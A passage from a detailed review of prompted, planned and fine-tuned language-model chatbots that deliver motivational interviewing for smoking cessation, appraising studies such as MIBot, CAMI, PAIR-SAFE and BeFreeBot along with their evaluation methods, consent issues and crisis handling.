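The percentages look better than the final ratings because they exclude the initial decline, which happened before any intervention could take effect. Even with behaviour-specific instructions, the students ended nearly eight points below where they began.

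Waiting for signs of drift before sending a message had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. The full persona worked somewhat better than the reminder, but the effects of both were mostly brief. On the fixed schedule, ratings stayed roughly level across intervals with a message and fell by about five points across intervals without one. This comparison is rough because the intervals without a message include the steep early decline, but it suggests that the effect of a single repetition fades quickly.

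The 87% needs a further qualification because the model that wrote the instructions was given the same 18 items that the judges used for scoring. It could therefore steer the student towards those items without improving the overall portrayal. Its target was also the student's behaviour in the first four turns, so it would have preserved a poor start as well as a good one. The students may also have had a natural reason to show fewer symptoms, since someone who has already described losing their homework need not mention it again.

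### Applying the remedies to an MI counsellor

Leins and colleagues studied simulated students, so applying their findings to counsellors is an inference. An inattentive student is very different from a model's default persona, and the researchers left out personas with mild or no symptoms because earlier work had found little drift in them. A warm, attentive counsellor is much closer to the default and might hold up better. Holding back advice is the part of MI that goes against the model's habits, so the model may start giving advice while keeping its friendly tone.

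Repeating the persona also suits only one of the failures in an MI conversation. It may help when the counsellor has begun to lecture. But if the counsellor praises the smoker in every reply, repeating a prompt that encourages affirmations could make the problem worse. And if the model still hasn't asked why the smoker wants to quit after twenty turns, a reminder to be a good MI counsellor doesn't include the missing question.

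A behaviour-specific instruction could address all of these problems. For the smoker, it might read: "Your last four replies praised the client. Leave praise out of the next one, and ask what made them start thinking about quitting." Turn-by-turn planners work similarly. Viranda and colleagues also suggest that a system should explicitly track completed and remaining steps.

Such an instruction depends on accurate measurement, but ARC's automatic coder missed half of the drift that people saw, and AutoMISC is unreliable on rare codes. It also depends on the choice of measure. A monitor that aimed for a high percentage of complex reflections would trigger instructions to produce more of them, although recent models already produce little else.

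## Planners, checkers and fine-tuning

When a single prompt leaves too much to the model, developers can add a planner, which gives the model a specific instruction before each reply, or a checker, which reads the finished reply and may send it back. They can also fine-tune the model on MI conversations so that it needs less instruction. To see how these designs differ, suppose the smoker has just typed, "I know I should quit, but a cigarette is the only break I get all day."

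### Choosing a technique first

The simplest planner is part of MIBot v6.3B, which Ali built as the successor to the single-prompt v6.3A. v6.3B uses two copies of GPT-4o. The first summarises the smoker's remark and the session so far, looks for change talk and sustain talk, and notes whether the smoker has agreed to hear advice. It then chooses one of 14 techniques, a list that expands the MITI's ten codes to include double-sided reflections, summaries and ending the conversation. The techniques have numbers instead of names, to limit the influence of what GPT-4o already learned about MITI codes. The second copy receives MIBot's usual prompt plus an instruction to write a reply using the chosen technique.

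Ali tested this version with 93 smokers and compared them with the 106 who had talked to the single-prompt version:

| | Single prompt | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in confidence after a week (scale of 0 to 10) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Smokers whose confidence rose | 61% | 73% |
| Average rise in the importance of quitting | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Perceived empathy (CARE, out of 50) | 42 | 36 |
| MI-consistent | 99% | 99% |
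| R:Q | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Change talk | 68% | 64% |

The planner nearly doubled the ratio of reflections to questions, but the smokers felt less understood. They rated it below even the half-scripted MIBot v5.2 on three of the CARE questions (feeling at ease, telling their story and being listened to). Ali suggests that the second copy has to use the chosen technique even when another would fit better, which disturbs the rhythm of the conversation.

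The two groups took part at different times, without random assignment, so the comparison is rough. The sessions varied so much that the difference in change talk could easily be due to chance. The average gain in confidence was the same in both groups. Still, this is the only one of these planners that researchers have compared with a full MI prompt on real smokers.

### Finding a topic that motivates the client

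Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, describe a planner with more steps:

1. **State.** A model infers the client's TTM stage. The smoker's remark has two sides, so it should count as contemplation.
2. **Topic.** If the client is still in precontemplation, CAMI searches for a subject that might motivate them. It uses a tree with five broad topics (health, economy, relationships, law and education), 14 narrower ones and 59 specific ones, such as hypertension. It starts with the broad topics for up to six turns. After that it can move to a more specific topic, try a neighbouring one or go back up the tree, depending on how the client responds.
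3. **Strategy.** A model chooses one or two MI strategies for the reply.
4. **Reply.** If there are two strategies, CAMI writes one reply for each and a third that combines them. A model then picks the most coherent.

The researchers tested CAMI on 38 simulated clients, with five sessions each. A session succeeded if the client became motivated to change by the end. They compared it with a single prompt that described the task and MI techniques, and with versions of CAMI that lacked some of the steps:

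| Counsellor | Success with GPT-4o | Success with Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Strategy only | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| Strategy and state | 38.4% | 42.6% |
| Strategy, state and topic (CAMI) | 53.1% | 51.1% |

Inferring the client's state added only half a percentage point on either model, though Yang and colleagues call it critical, along with topic exploration. On GPT-4o, most of the gain came from topic exploration, especially with clients whose motivation involved relationships, for whom success rose from 32.5% to 70%.

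This gain may not carry over to real people. The researchers built the topic tree partly from AnnoMI, which also supplied the simulated clients, so the tree probably covers what motivates them. In the same team's earlier simulator, a client moved on to contemplation when the counsellor mentioned their hidden motivation. If these clients work the same way, a counsellor that searches systematically through topics has a large advantage. A real smoker's reason for quitting may not be in the tree, and an MI counsellor would ask the smoker for it.

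Three of the paper's co-authors, two of them with counselling expertise, also rated sessions with five of the clients. They preferred CAMI to the strategy-only version but rated it below good human counsellors. CAMI asked too many questions and kept reflecting the positive side of the problem behaviour, which with the smoker would mean repeatedly returning to how good the break feels.

### Keeping a record of the conversation

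The planner in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* keeps a structured record of goals, problems, experiences and plans. After the smoker's remark, the record might contain the goal of quitting and the problem that smoking provides the only break of the day. A problem entry also has fields for the harm the problem does and the client's need to improve it, which would still be empty.

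The system then finds the five moments most similar to this one in a collection taken from five professional MI sessions. Using these as examples, GPT-4o decides whether to ask, affirm, reflect or summarise, which entries to refer to and which missing information to seek. Here it might decide to ask about the need to improve, and a final step would turn this into a question such as "What makes you feel you should quit?" Because the record is separate from the transcript, a detail such as a father's heart attack would remain available long after the turn that mentioned it had dropped out of the prompt.

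The researchers recruited 192 people online, 48 for each of four systems, to discuss their diet or anything else they wanted to change. One system was an ordinary few-shot prompt with five excerpts from MI sessions. Another kept the record but had no step for choosing a strategy. Trained coders labelled the sentences:

| | Few-shot prompt | Record only | Record and strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that violate MI | 9.8% | 13.7% | 0% |
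| Sentences that ask or reflect | 12% | 46% | 87% |
| Complex reflections | 50% | 49% | 36% |
| R:Q | 1.06 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

The full system eliminated violations, but it needed the strategy step to do so. The record alone did no better than the few-shot prompt. Questions meant to bring out change talk or plans made up about 18% of the full system's sentences and 1% of the few-shot prompt's. The full system did slightly worse on the two measures of reflection.

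The full system's effect on clients was less clear. People discussing their diet produced twice as much change talk with it as with the few-shot prompt (4.0 statements per session against 2.0), but people who chose their own topic produced the same amount with both (3.9). With the few-shot prompt, about 80% of the change talk came after a piece of advice.

Users reported feeling most motivated after talking to the few-shot system, which gave them practical solutions. The researchers interpret this as overreliance on AI, citing earlier findings that people dislike systems that make them think for themselves. A simpler explanation may be that some participants were ready to change and reasonably wanted advice, since the study did not select for ambivalence. The full system also sometimes repeated itself or gave replies that didn't fit the user's request. The study followed participants for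 only one session, so it can't show which system helped more.

### A workflow for the four tasks

Aimi, a coaching system that runs on Llama 3.3 70B, follows MI's four tasks in order. Shenoi, Li and colleagues tested it on physical activity in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (July 2026), but the same steps would apply to the smoker. One model call checks whether the conversation has met the goals of the current task, such as building trust during the engaging task, and if so, moves on to the next. Another checks whether the client has gone off topic. If a client who is already planning begins to doubt the goal, a third check returns the session to evoking. Aimi then drafts a response plan from strategies suited to the current task before writing the reply.

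Shenoi and colleagues argue that this structure reduces the drift that comes with single prompts and prevents advice from coming too early. They did not test either claim, because they compared Aimi with a novice human coach and a scripted chatbot, not with a single prompt. Eighteen adults pretended to be inactive and talked to all three:

| Median | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
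| R:Q | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| MI-consistent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |

Aimi's lead over the coach was statistically significant for change talk but not for the two measures of reflection, and the participants' ratings of the three did not differ significantly. One expert did all the coding. Twelve of the 18 participants already met the guidelines for physical activity, so they may have found it easy to give reasons to exercise.

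Their comments resemble those about Dr. Anderson, the alcohol counsellor. They found Aimi fluid and personal, but many disliked the constant paraphrasing. One complained of "too many questions instead of really offering a suggestion". Shenoi and colleagues call this a conflict between fidelity and engagement and recommend telling clients in advance what MI will require of them.

### Checking for harm

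MIBot has four observers that monitor the conversation alongside the counsellor, and Ali and colleagues describe three of them. The moderator checks each reply before the smoker sees it and judges whether it could encourage self-harm, which includes suggesting a cigarette. For example, it should reject a draft that told the smoker both the break and the cigarette were worth keeping. GPT-4o would then write another, up to five times. In both MIBot studies, the system always produced an acceptable reply within four attempts.

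The end classifier looks for signs that the smoker or the counsellor wants to end the conversation. If it finds any, it has the counsellor summarise and ask whether the smoker would like to continue. Another classifier detects participants who deliberately leave the subject of smoking. The fourth observer, described in Ali's thesis, is a usage tracker that limited the length of sessions because participants were paid for their time. It cut some conversations short.

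The developers tuned the observers according to the consequences of a mistake. The moderator raises many false alarms, but each one only takes the time needed to write another reply. The off-topic classifier treats unclear cases as on-topic, because a false alarm could remove a serious participant from the data. Both the single-prompt and the two-stage MIBot ran with all of these observers, so neither study shows how the chatbot would have behaved without them.

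### Checking for good MI

The checker in PAIR-SAFE, by Kim and colleagues, assesses quality as well as safety, based on the latest reply and the few turns before it. If the draft reply to the smoker were "Have you thought about going for a walk instead?", the checker might flag it as directive and recommend more reflection. A reply passes if its MITI scores reach thresholds halfway between the averages for good and poor human sessions.

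Kim and colleagues compared this with the same counsellor prompt without a checker, and with a generic checker told to check for safety, helpfulness and empathy. The generic checker sent back only 0.4% of replies and made almost no difference. The MITI checker sent back 33%. With GPT-6 Sol as the counsellor, it raised the number of affirmations, bids for collaboration and statements supporting autonomy from 0.46 to 1.10 per turn. It also raised the partnership score from 4.5 to 5.0 and produced the very high R:Q described earlier.

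The same checker scored the finished conversations, so these gains partly show that the counsellor learned to meet the checker's criteria. Better evidence comes from 60 mental health professionals, who rated single replies from before and after revision without using the MITI. They gave the revised replies higher scores for safety (4.4 against 4.0 out of 5), empathy (4.4 against 4.1) and how actionable they were (3.4 against 2.9). But ratings of single replies could easily miss the loss of useful open questions that the clinician found in some revisions.

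Later rounds of revision help less than the first, though the drop is gradual. The share of conversations that met a quality threshold rose from 69% to 77% after one round, 84% after two and 88% after four. Average MITI scores did not improve meaningfully after the first round, so Kim and colleagues recommend stopping there.

### Fine-tuning on MI conversations

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model real or invented conversations and trains it to produce the counsellor's next reply. For a reply made of the words w₁ to wₙ, it minimises

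loss = −[ log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ) ]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the right word, given everything before it. Unlike the preference training that Chen and colleagues used against confrontation, it needs no rejected replies. After training, the model answers the smoker in a single step, with no planner or checker.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (June 2026), Hu, Yang and colleagues applied this to Chinese, for which there is little MI data. They had GPT-4 rewrite 2,040 ordinary counselling dialogues as MI, then trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,000 of the rewritten dialogues. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W.

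For the prompted baseline, they gave the original models a single instruction to act as a counsellor with 20 years of experience and use MI. They compared the replies with those in the 40 remaining dialogues using BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the score from about 2 to about 6 for all three models. The gain mostly shows that the models learned GPT-4's wording, since GPT-4 had written both the training replies and the reference replies. A good reflection that used different words from the reference would get a low score.

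Human coders used the MITI only on the trained models, so the study can't show whether training improved their MI. The coders compared 30 conversations, in which researchers played the clients, with 30 human sessions from AnnoMI:

| | Trained models | Human sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 24–31% | 37% |
| R:Q | 1.1–1.3 | 1.4 |
| Gives information, per session | 3.2–4.5 | 1.1 |
| Persuades without permission, per session | 2.3–3.8 | 1.6 |
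| Exchanges per session | 17–19 | 58 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models approach human counsellors on several core measures, and the global scores were similar. But the human sessions were about three times as long. Per exchange, the models gave information roughly ten times as often as the humans and persuaded clients five to eight times as often. The global scores also barely varied, so they are little help in comparing the models. One model received a 4 on all four scales in every session.

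### Training a separate reasoning module

*MIThinker* trains a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to plan the reply instead of writing it. The model reads the conversation and writes a private note of about 300 tokens, which GPT-4o or Llama 70B then uses to write the reply. For the smoker, the note might record a belief (smoking is harmful), a desire (to keep the break), an intention, an emotion and the level of trust, and then recommend a reflection.

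Real counsellors don't write such notes, so the researchers had a model reconstruct them from 110 good AnnoMI sessions. They kept a note if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer in meaning to the real counsellor's than the one it wrote without a note, and otherwise revised it up to five times. After supervised training on these notes, they used reinforcement learning. The module wrote several notes for the same moment, and each received a reward:

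reward = correct format + agreement with the reconstructed notes + sound reasoning

Training then made notes with above-average rewards more likely.

The researchers used the same simulated clients as Yang and colleagues, and also timed each system:

| Counsellor, with GPT-4o | Success | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 31.5% | 1.6 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 33.2% | 2.9 |
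| MIThinker's notes | 46.8% | 4.8 |
| CAMI | 53.1% | 32.8 |

The trained notes produced most of CAMI's gain in about a seventh of the time. General instructions to reason produced very little gain. The module's R:Q was much higher than the single prompt's (1.17 against 0.28). Nearly all of that increase came from supervised training, before reinforcement learning.

The test was easier for MIThinker than it looks. The 38 simulated clients come from AnnoMI's 110 good sessions, and the researchers trained the module on 90 of those. If each client comes from a different session, at least 18 come from training sessions. Experts who checked the notes judged the choice of strategy rational only 65% of the time.

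### What the extra steps cost

In a live chat, 33 seconds is a long wait. The human coach in Aimi's study took a median of 38 seconds to reply, and several participants lost interest. Aimi took 4.8 seconds. The schema-guided system's user study excluded CAMI, partly because CAMI took over 28 seconds to reply. Running some of CAMI's steps at the same time could reduce the delay to about 20 seconds, according to *MIThinker*.

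Each step also adds a model call, and most of these calls need the conversation so far as input. PAIR-SAFE makes two calls for every reply and a third for the 33% it revises, an average of about 2.3 calls instead of one. Fine-tuning takes a lot of work at the start but adds none of these calls afterwards.

Each added step can also introduce errors. CAMI inferred the right stage for 93% of turns, so if its errors were independent, it would have about a 50% chance of getting the stage wrong at least once in ten turns. A wrong stage affects the choice of topic and strategy, and the model that writes the reply is likely to follow those choices. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how errors accumulate. However, a planner's choices are visible, so a developer can trace a bad reply to a wrong stage and correct that step.

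The evaluations also have weaknesses. An automatic classifier rated CAMI 96.6% MI-consistent, but the schema-guided system's human coders labelled 12 simulated CAMI sessions and found that 18.3% of all CAMI's sentences violated MI. The measures' different formulas alone can't explain the gap, because CAMI's percentage leaves out neutral sentences, and this should make violations look more common.

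### Whether stronger models still benefit

All four planners ran on models from 2024. Newer models can reason before they reply, which may replace some of what a planner does. In MIThinker's tests, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded only 33% of the time, hardly more than the single prompt, but that model is far weaker than current ones.

The best evidence on newer models comes from PAIR-SAFE, which Kim and colleagues tested on five counsellor models ranging from Qwen3-8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Sol. The gains did not shrink with stronger models. Partnership improved by 0.9 standard deviations on Qwen3-8B and by 1.1 on GPT-6 Sol. However, without a checker, GPT-6 Sol persuaded or confronted clients only about once in 200 turns, and the checker did not lower that rate. It made the model use more reflections and affirmations, which recent models already tend to overuse.

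Zhu and colleagues' MI-Evoke did much better than MIBot's prompt on GPT-5.2, which suggests that turn-by-turn planning may still help with timing. But MI-Evoke got the client's stage from the simulator, and nobody has yet shown how much of the gain would remain if the planner had to infer the stage from what a real smoker types.

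## Effects on clients and limits on use

The fullest results with real clients come from MIBot v6.3A, the smoking chatbot that runs on a single long prompt. Ali and colleagues recruited 159 smokers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and kept the 106 who seemed most likely to need MI. All of them said they smoked at least five cigarettes a day, and all but three rated their confidence in quitting at 5 or below out of 10. The other three were confident but cared little about quitting. Each smoker had one text conversation with MIBot, typically lasting about 20 minutes, and earned £5.50 for the session and £1 for a follow-up survey a week later.

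### What changed after one conversation

The smokers' ratings on the readiness ruler changed as follows:

| Average rating (0 to 10) | Before | Just after | A week later | Change after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Readiness to start now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

MIBot is meant to move smokers towards a decision to quit. Confidence was the main measure, but the question about readiness is the closest to that decision. After a week, smokers were on average more confident that they could quit, but any increase in their readiness was small and uncertain.

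Individual changes varied widely around the averages. About 60% of the smokers gained confidence, and 15 of the 106 gained five points or more. Ali and colleagues report that about 14% lost confidence. Mahmood's (2025) thesis, *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot*, gives that figure as 20% in one place and 13% in another.

AutoMISC, the team's automatic coder, rated 98% of MIBot's utterances as MI-consistent and counted 1.3 reflections per question. Of the smokers' statements for or against change, 59% were change talk, slightly more than the 53% in good human demonstration sessions. Ali's later thesis gives 68% for the same smokers, probably because a newer version of the coder labelled the transcripts. That nine-point difference is larger than the six-point gap between MIBot and the human sessions, so the gap means little.

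MIBot also talked far more than its clients, despite the instruction in its prompt "Do not talk more than your client". According to the averages in Mahmood's thesis, a typical conversation had 58 counsellor utterances of about 15 words and 23 client utterances of about 7, so MIBot wrote more than 80% of the words.

On the CARE scale of perceived empathy, MIBot averaged 42 out of 50, compared with 46 for nurses in an earlier study. It got full marks from 11% of the smokers, against 48% for the nurses. The smokers rated MIBot highest for being positive and lowest for helping them make a plan. Although 92% enjoyed the conversation, only 66% found it helpful. Mahmood reports that those who enjoyed it but didn't find it helpful often wanted more direct advice or concrete tools. One smoker was glad that MIBot "didn't lecture me", while another found it "Too accepting".

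### Other explanations for the rise in confidence

Everyone in the trial talked to MIBot, so there was no comparison group. Several things other than good counselling could therefore have raised the ratings.

One is regression to the mean. A single rating partly reflects the mood of the moment. When researchers keep only people who gave a low first rating, they keep many who were having an unusually low moment, and those people will tend to give a higher rating next time whatever happens in between. If ratings are about equally spread out on both occasions, the size of the effect is

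expected rise = (1 − r) × (average of everyone screened − average of those selected)

where r is the correlation between two ratings by the same people when nothing has happened to change them. The selected smokers averaged 2.8. If the other 53 all scored between 6 and 10, the average for everyone screened was somewhere between 3.9 and 5.2. With r at 0.7, a plausible value for a one-question rating, regression alone would raise confidence by 0.3 to 0.7 points. That is a meaningful part of the 1.7 points, but not all of it.

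The three smokers who started with very high confidence lost 1.7 points on average, which Mahmood attributes to regression to the mean. The 31 who started at 0 or 1 gained 2.2 points, more than any other group, and Mahmood takes this as a sign that MIBot helps the least confident smokers most. But regression to the mean would also raise low scores, which Mahmood does not recognise.

Most of the rise had also appeared by the end of the session, before moods had much time to change, which makes regression a weaker explanation. But the rise could still reflect participants giving the answers they thought were wanted. After 20 minutes discussing quitting, people can guess what the researchers hope to see, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that paid participants may give the answers they think will get them paid.

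Results from the early MIBot that replied only "Thank you" suggest that being asked about smoking may also help. Mahmood found no significant difference in confidence gains between the half-scripted v5.2 (1.3 points) and the fully generated v6.3A (1.7 points), but v6.3A scored much higher for empathy (42 against 36). Removing the script clearly improved the experience, but its effect on confidence is uncertain.

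Mahmood also compares MIBot's effect size (0.71 standard deviations) with the 0.2 to 0.4 typical of digital programmes. This comparison is biased in MIBot's favour because its figure measures the whole change over time, including any due to regression to the mean or participants' wish to please, whereas a controlled trial subtracts the change in the comparison group.

### Attempts to quit

Of the 106 smokers, 34 reported trying to go without cigarettes for at least a day in the week before the conversation, and 37 reported trying in the week after it.

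Mahmood highlights the 15 people who tried to quit afterwards but not before, and describes this rate as similar to the results of other brief interventions. But of the 34 people who had tried before, only 22 tried again and 12 did not. The net gain was three people, which could easily be chance. The count is also a crude measure of progress, because someone who had already quit successfully might not report a new attempt.

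Smokers who had tried to quit in the week before the conversation gained 2.6 points in confidence, compared with 1.2 for the rest. The recent attempters may have been more receptive to MIBot, or may already have been on their way to quitting. The study did not measure how many people stopped smoking.

### Aipaca and the 5A's

Two smaller studies tested prompted chatbots that borrow from MI but follow a more directive plan. In Liu, Calle and colleagues' *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, 29 smokers each had one session with a GPT-4 chatbot. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The prompt casts the model as a tobacco treatment specialist and combines MI skills with the 5A's, a standard sequence for brief smoking advice: *ask* about tobacco use, *advise* on ways to quit, *assess* readiness,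 *assist* with a plan and *arrange* a quit date. Before the study, Aipaca scored 81% on a certification exam for human specialists, which has a pass mark of 70%.

| Self-rating | Before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to quit (10-point ladder) | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Belief in own ability to quit (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Knowledge of ways to quit (0 to 100) | 57 | 77 |
| Knowledge of health risks (0 to 100) | 83 | 86 |

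All four changes were statistically significant. Unlike MIBot, Aipaca raised readiness, but the researchers measured it only immediately after the session, when MIBot's users had also given higher ratings. The study had no comparison group or follow-up. The large gain in knowledge is easier to credit to the chatbot, since one of its tasks was to explain ways to quit.

To assess fidelity, Liu and colleagues read all 29 transcripts turn by turn and found three recurring patterns. Aipaca referred back to what the smoker had said, restated it with a follow-up question, and moved gradually from the smoker's history to a joint plan. They describe these patterns as consistent with MI, but they did not score the sessions with the MITI or MISC.

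Some of their examples would probably score poorly. One smoker, who had been in hospital with heart trouble, said they wanted to stay healthy and live a long life. Aipaca called this a compelling reason and explained that quitting cuts the risk of heart disease. The smoker's statement was strong change talk, and an MI counsellor would probably have asked what they wanted those extra years for.

The 5A's also put advice before the assessment of readiness and take everyone through to a quit date. That suits a smoker who wants to stop next week, but for someone in the contemplation stage it introduces the early planning that MIBot's prompt discourages. Users disagreed about how hard Aipaca pushed them. One compared it to "a helicopter mom", and another wanted it to be stricter.

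### BeFreeBot

In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms describes a longer trial in which 23 smokers had access to BeFreeBot, a GPT-4o counsellor, for four weeks. Its instructions tell it to be empathetic, ask follow-up questions, keep replies under 50 words and base its advice on three official documents about quitting. It supplemented BeFree, a programme that sends one or two automated texts a day. Participants had to set a quit date within a week of joining.

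After four weeks, 7 of the 23 participants reported that they had not smoked for seven days, counting the four who did not answer as smokers. Of the 19 who answered, 17 had tried to quit. These are behavioural outcomes, but they cannot be attributed to the chatbot given the study's design. Participants had already agreed to a quit date and were receiving BeFree's daily texts, which Abroms modelled on programmes that had doubled the chances of quitting. Seven of the 23 never texted BeFreeBot.

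The fidelity check concerned the chatbot's instructions and US treatment guidelines, and it shows how far "fidelity" can differ between studies:

| What coders checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Reply stayed on the topic of quitting | 324 of 328 replies |
| Reply was under 50 words | 309 of 328 replies |
| Reply did not contradict the guidelines | 328 of 328 replies |
| Chatbot recommended approved medication | 14 of 16 conversations |
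| Chatbot introduced itself before its first answer | 7 of 16 conversations |

BeFreeBot gets credit here for recommending medication. A MITI coder would probably record the same recommendation as persuasion without permission unless the smoker had asked for it or agreed to hear it, so a chatbot could score perfectly on this check and badly on the MITI.

### MI compared with confrontation

Single-arm studies cannot show whether using MI in a chatbot makes a difference. He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, tested this by randomly assigning smokers to one of two chatbots, both called Roby. One used MI. The other volunteered facts about the risks, challenged excuses such as "I only smoke in social situations", and gave direct advice on how to quit. Neither chatbot used a generative model; the software chose from replies the researchers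 had written in advance.

The 229 smokers who completed both short sessions gave these average ratings at the end:

| | MI chatbot | Confrontational chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to quit (0 to 10) | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Belief in own ability to resist smoking (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Perceived empathy (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Bond and agreement with the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.4 |

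The MI chatbot was more pleasant to talk to, but the final ratings of intention and ability were practically the same in both groups. In an exploratory analysis, intention rose by 0.55 points between the first and second sessions with the MI chatbot and by 0.22 with the other, a statistically significant difference. He and colleagues had not planned to test this, so the result is tentative and needs to be confirmed.

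The contrast between the chatbots may have been too mild to reveal a difference. The confrontational script was not aggressive, and its users rated its resemblance to MI at 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the MI version. One user had expected to hear "you have to quit" and was surprised that it wasn't like that. In addition, the participants were students with little dependence on nicotine, who averaged 21 years of age and five cigarettes a day. Older, heavier smokers who have heard the warnings for decades might react more strongly to hearing them again.

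The result shows that empathy and satisfaction can improve considerably without a matching change in what people intend to do, so relying on those measures alone could mislead developers. MIBot's move from scripted to fully generated responses also suggests this.

### The wider evidence

*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of AI systems that deliver MI, covering work published from 2018 to February 2025. Six of the studies concerned smoking, and three were randomised trials. All three trials used scripted or rule-based chatbots, so none tested a prompted language model.

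Six of the 15 studies in Karve and colleagues' review assessed MI fidelity, but none, as the review describes them, formally coded a chatbot's complete conversations with real clients. In three, experts rated individual outputs, such as single reflections. Karve and colleagues describe the other three as lacking a formal coding tool, but they are mistaken about one of them. The developers of the alcohol counsellor Dr. Anderson did use MITI codes, though the codes applied to replies that GPT-4 wrote inside human counsellors' sessions.

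The evidence on behaviour is thinner still. Karve and colleagues credit three studies with significant changes in behaviour:

- Users of Woebot, a rule-based chatbot for people with substance use problems, reported fewer cravings and less substance use. This was a pilot with 101 people and no comparison group.
- A ChatGPT-based coach reportedly led to more requests for help with quitting smoking. The review's own tables describe that study as a prototype for fitness and nutrition with 11 participants, so this entry may be an error.
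- An earlier trial by He and colleagues reportedly produced a stronger intention to quit with MI than with a neutral chatbot. Intention isn't behaviour, and He and colleagues themselves write that the two styles did not differ significantly.

That leaves one uncontrolled pilot of a scripted system. No study in the review measured long-term behaviour. The later CounselLLM study included a comparison system but measured only how likely people thought they were to change their diet.

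There is better evidence on behaviour for smoking chatbots in general. Liu and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five randomised trials with 58,796 participants, in which people offered a conversational program were 1.29 times as likely to be abstinent after six months (95% interval 1.13 to 1.46). If 10% of a comparison group quit, about 13% would quit with the chatbot. These programs were older and used various methods, including daily coaching inside an app and acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to tolerate cravings. The result makes it plausible that a chatbot can help people stop smoking, but it isn't evidence that MI or a language model adds to the benefit. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial of MIBot against a simpler digital intervention, which would come closer to testing that.

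### Telling clients about the method

Dr. Anderson's prompt forbids the model to mention MI to the client, which makes clinical sense. Human counsellors don't announce that they are about to offer a double-sided reflection, because doing so would shift the client's attention from their own reasons for change to the counsellor's technique. A client who feels handled may also start to resist, and few people would find the terminology useful.

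The objection is about informed consent. MI is gentle, but it steers the client towards change. If the smoker with the cigarette break believes the chatbot is just a good listener, they have not agreed to this influence and can't decide whether they want it. The objection is stronger when a company or an insurer has chosen the goal, since the client may not share it.

A developer can address both concerns by explaining the method before the conversation, as Shenoi and colleagues recommend, and avoiding jargon. A short notice might read: "This is an AI program. It will ask about your smoking and pay special attention to any reasons you give for changing. It won't tell you to quit." If a client later asks what the chatbot is doing, it should answer truthfully, and a complete ban on mentioning MI could prevent that.

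Such a notice would not necessarily make clients wary. In He and colleagues' interviews, some smokers had expected an authority figure to scold them, and most later found the chatbot less judgmental than they had feared. Telling them in advance that it would not lecture them might have lowered their resistance.

The app or website itself should tell users that they are talking to an AI, because a model may fail to do so. BeFreeBot's instructions required it to introduce itself as an AI counsellor before its first answer, but it did so in fewer than half of its conversations. The consequences were small in that study, because participants had received an introductory text when they enrolled and had signed a consent form. The form also told them that staff would read their messages, which people discussing drinking or drug use would want to know. MIBot's consent form warned that talking about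 smoking could cause stress or temporarily increase cravings.

### Clients in crisis

Conversations about smoking easily turn to distress. In MIBot's trial, 56% of the conversations touched on stress and coping, and smokers described cigarettes as a way to calm down or get through problems at work and at home.

If a client in a session about smoking says they no longer care whether they wake up tomorrow, even skilled MI is the wrong response. The counsellor should stop exploring ambivalence about cigarettes, ask directly about suicide and help the client reach someone who can keep them safe. A model told to reflect feelings, respect autonomy and bring the conversation back to smoking might give an accurate, warm reflection and then continue discussing cigarettes.

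MIBot's safeguards might not catch a client in danger. Its moderator checks only the counsellor's messages, so a sympathetic reflection would pass, and none of the other observers is designed to recognise that a client is at risk. Mahmood lists limited ability to handle crises among the system's weaknesses. A developer would need a separate check on the client's messages, with a fixed response and a route to a human.

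Staff in the BeFreeBot study read all the conversations two or three times a week and found no alarming replies. This is a reasonable precaution in a study of 23 people, but it could leave a person in crisis waiting for days and would be expensive with thousands of users.

### Wrong medical advice

MI gives clients a lot of control over the plan, and some plans are dangerous. A heavy drinker who decides to stop overnight may have seizures. Quitting smoking can raise the level of some medicines in the blood, including clozapine, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia. A model that praises the client's determination and asks about next steps could score well on the MITI while failing to recognise that the client needs a doctor. MI allows a counsellor to raise such concerns with the client's permission, and a prompt should list the ones the model must always raise.

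In a related field, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. Such advice might be harmless to many people, but it can harm someone with an eating disorder.

The smoking studies are only partly reassuring. None of BeFreeBot's 328 replies contradicted the guidelines, but even if the replies were independent of each other, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%. Aipaca comfortably passed the certification exam with 81%, but lost about a fifth of the marks on its own subject. Newer models may do better. Karve and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed described no specific measures against false or inappropriate replies.

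### What the law permits

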